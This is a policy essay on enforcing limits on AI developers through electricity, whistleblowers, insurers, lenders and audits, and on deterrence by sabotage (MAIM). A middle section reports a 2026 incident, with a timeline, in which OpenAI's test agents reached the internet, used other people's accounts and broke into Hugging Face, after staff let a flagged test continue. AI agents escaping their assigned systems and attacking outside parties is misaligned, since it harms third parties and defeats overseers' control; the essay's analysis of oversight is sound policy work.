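The company would find it harder to hide the physical evidence. Based on Epoch AI's factors, 60,000 H100s draw about 100 megawatts, including cooling. The utility or gas supplier would know that someone was running a large site, and the chip supplier would know who had bought the chips. These suppliers couldn't tell whether the machines were training a model or serving one to customers, so an inspector would have to find out.

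An employee could also tell the authorities. The law forbids developers to punish staff who report violations, but it protects only people whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. An electrician or chip engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Once inspectors found the run, electricity would be a more effective lever than its ratings suggest. If the cluster was used only to train the hidden model, cutting its power would not affect any hospital or hotel. But inspectors would have to find the run within the 90 days, because after that the company could copy the finished model to other machines. A monthly electricity bill could give them time to act, whereas an annual audit might come too late.

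### The attack on Hugging Face

The main dates of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in a test. Staff investigated and advised that they didn't need to stop it |
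| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI received a further alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, told Hugging Face and began containing them |
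| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were behind the attack until a week after it ended. On 12 July, an official with the power to shut down any data centre in the country wouldn't have known which one to choose.

The official might even have chosen the wrong one. The agents used software that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*. Investigators tracing the attack might have suspected Modal first. Shutting Modal down would have disrupted its other customers, and the models behind the attack would have kept running on OpenAI's machines.

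OpenAI's insurers and lenders couldn't have done anything about the attack before 20 July either, unless OpenAI had told them about its earlier alerts. Payment firms would probably have seen nothing, since the agents used other people's accounts instead of buying services. Hugging Face could act because it didn't need to know who was attacking. It cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

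An insurer or lender could have helped more by setting conditions beforehand, such as requiring OpenAI to stop any test in which agents went beyond their assigned systems and to get an outside review before restarting. OpenAI would then have had to examine the problem properly on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. But it calls this the first known attack of its kind, so an insurer might not have thought to include such a condition.

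Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models when the Homeland Security secretary orders it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Before 20 July, the secretary wouldn't have known which developer to give the order to. The bill would also require developers to report only incidents outside "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

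A company renting machines to OpenAI could have suspended the tests after 20 July if OpenAI had refused to stop them, but OpenAI began stopping them itself that day. It had also kept logs, searched them and admitted responsibility. Someone running a downloaded model on two rented servers might do none of this, and investigators might never find out whom to cut off.

### A state-backed developer abroad

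If several countries agree to limit the size of training runs, a government outside the agreement can still supply electricity, money and insurance to a developer that exceeds the limit. Other countries could stop selling that government chips and chipmaking machines, but the developer would keep the chips it already had.

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states could deter one another by threatening AI projects directly. A state that built far more capable AI than its rivals could threaten their survival, and so could an AI that escaped its control. The rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps by secretly disrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres. If each state expected this,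 none would try to get decisively ahead.

The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They compare it to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed (Wildeford, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). Under the proposal, states would also limit AI development at home, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*.

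A developer could avoid an attack by stopping, so the threat depends on its conduct. But no law gives one country a general right to sabotage another's data centres, and bombing one could start a war. It would also harm the site's other users, as the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf did in March.

The threat works only if rivals know how far a project has progressed. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than the three admit. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what the model inside can do. MIRI adds that rivals must be able to detect the project while there is still time to stop it from producing AI that is smarter than people. If the important advance were a better training method, rivals might not notice it until it was too late.

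*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. It expects sabotage to slow AI progress but not to halt it permanently. And if developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. This creates a conflict for governments, which also want developers to have good security so that nobody steals their models.

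*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of the plan in AI Frontiers, argues that superintelligence would give states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopted it. That answers the charge that the plan creates the danger. But deterrence requires each side to recognise when the other is about to cross a limit, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a project that had stayed within it.

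### How levers combine, and how they fail together

At home, a government can strengthen a weak penalty by linking it to insurance and loans. Suppose the law requires an audit, an insurer won't renew a developer's cover without one, and the developer's loan agreement requires the developer to stay insured. If the developer skips the audit, it faces a fine of up to $1 million. It also loses its insurance, which breaches the loan agreement, and the bank may then demand billions of dollars back. The bank only has to check whether the developer is insured, not whether a model is safe.

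This arrangement depends on a single audit, however. In an invented example, an insurer, a lender and a compute provider each overlook a dangerous practice 20% of the time. If they inspect the developer separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three overlook it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all three rely on the same audit, and the auditor is no better than they are, the chance is 20%, or 25 times as high. A careful developer that wrongly failed the audit could also lose its insurance, loan and computing at once.

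Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks, regulators and pension funds all relied on a few credit-rating agencies to judge the safety of mortgage investments, and the firms selling those investments paid for the ratings. When the ratings proved wrong, many institutions that had seemed to be making separate decisions lost money at the same time.

Illinois's law forbids developers from tying an auditor's payment to the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. The audit mainly checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework might pass. For security reasons, the developer can stop the auditor from copying documents. It can also remove trade secrets from the report before the public and the attorney general see it. An insurer or bank that wanted the full report would have to require it by contract.

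The technology trade group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. If only a few firms do the audits, though, one firm's mistake could affect several developers.

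A developer can also limit the scope of an outside review so that it excludes the developer's worst decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review therefore left out 27 June, when OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue. An insurer that relied on the review alone would have missed that decision, the one most important for it to know about.

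DLA Piper (2026) reports a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors. But if the government also required all auditors to use the same method, they might all miss the same problem.

Insurers, lenders and compute providers would be less likely to all miss the same violation if they used different evidence. An insurer could test a developer's models itself, and a compute provider could compare its billing records with what the developer told the auditor. A lender could require the developer to hand over its electricity bills, which might reveal a training run that the developer had left out of the audit.
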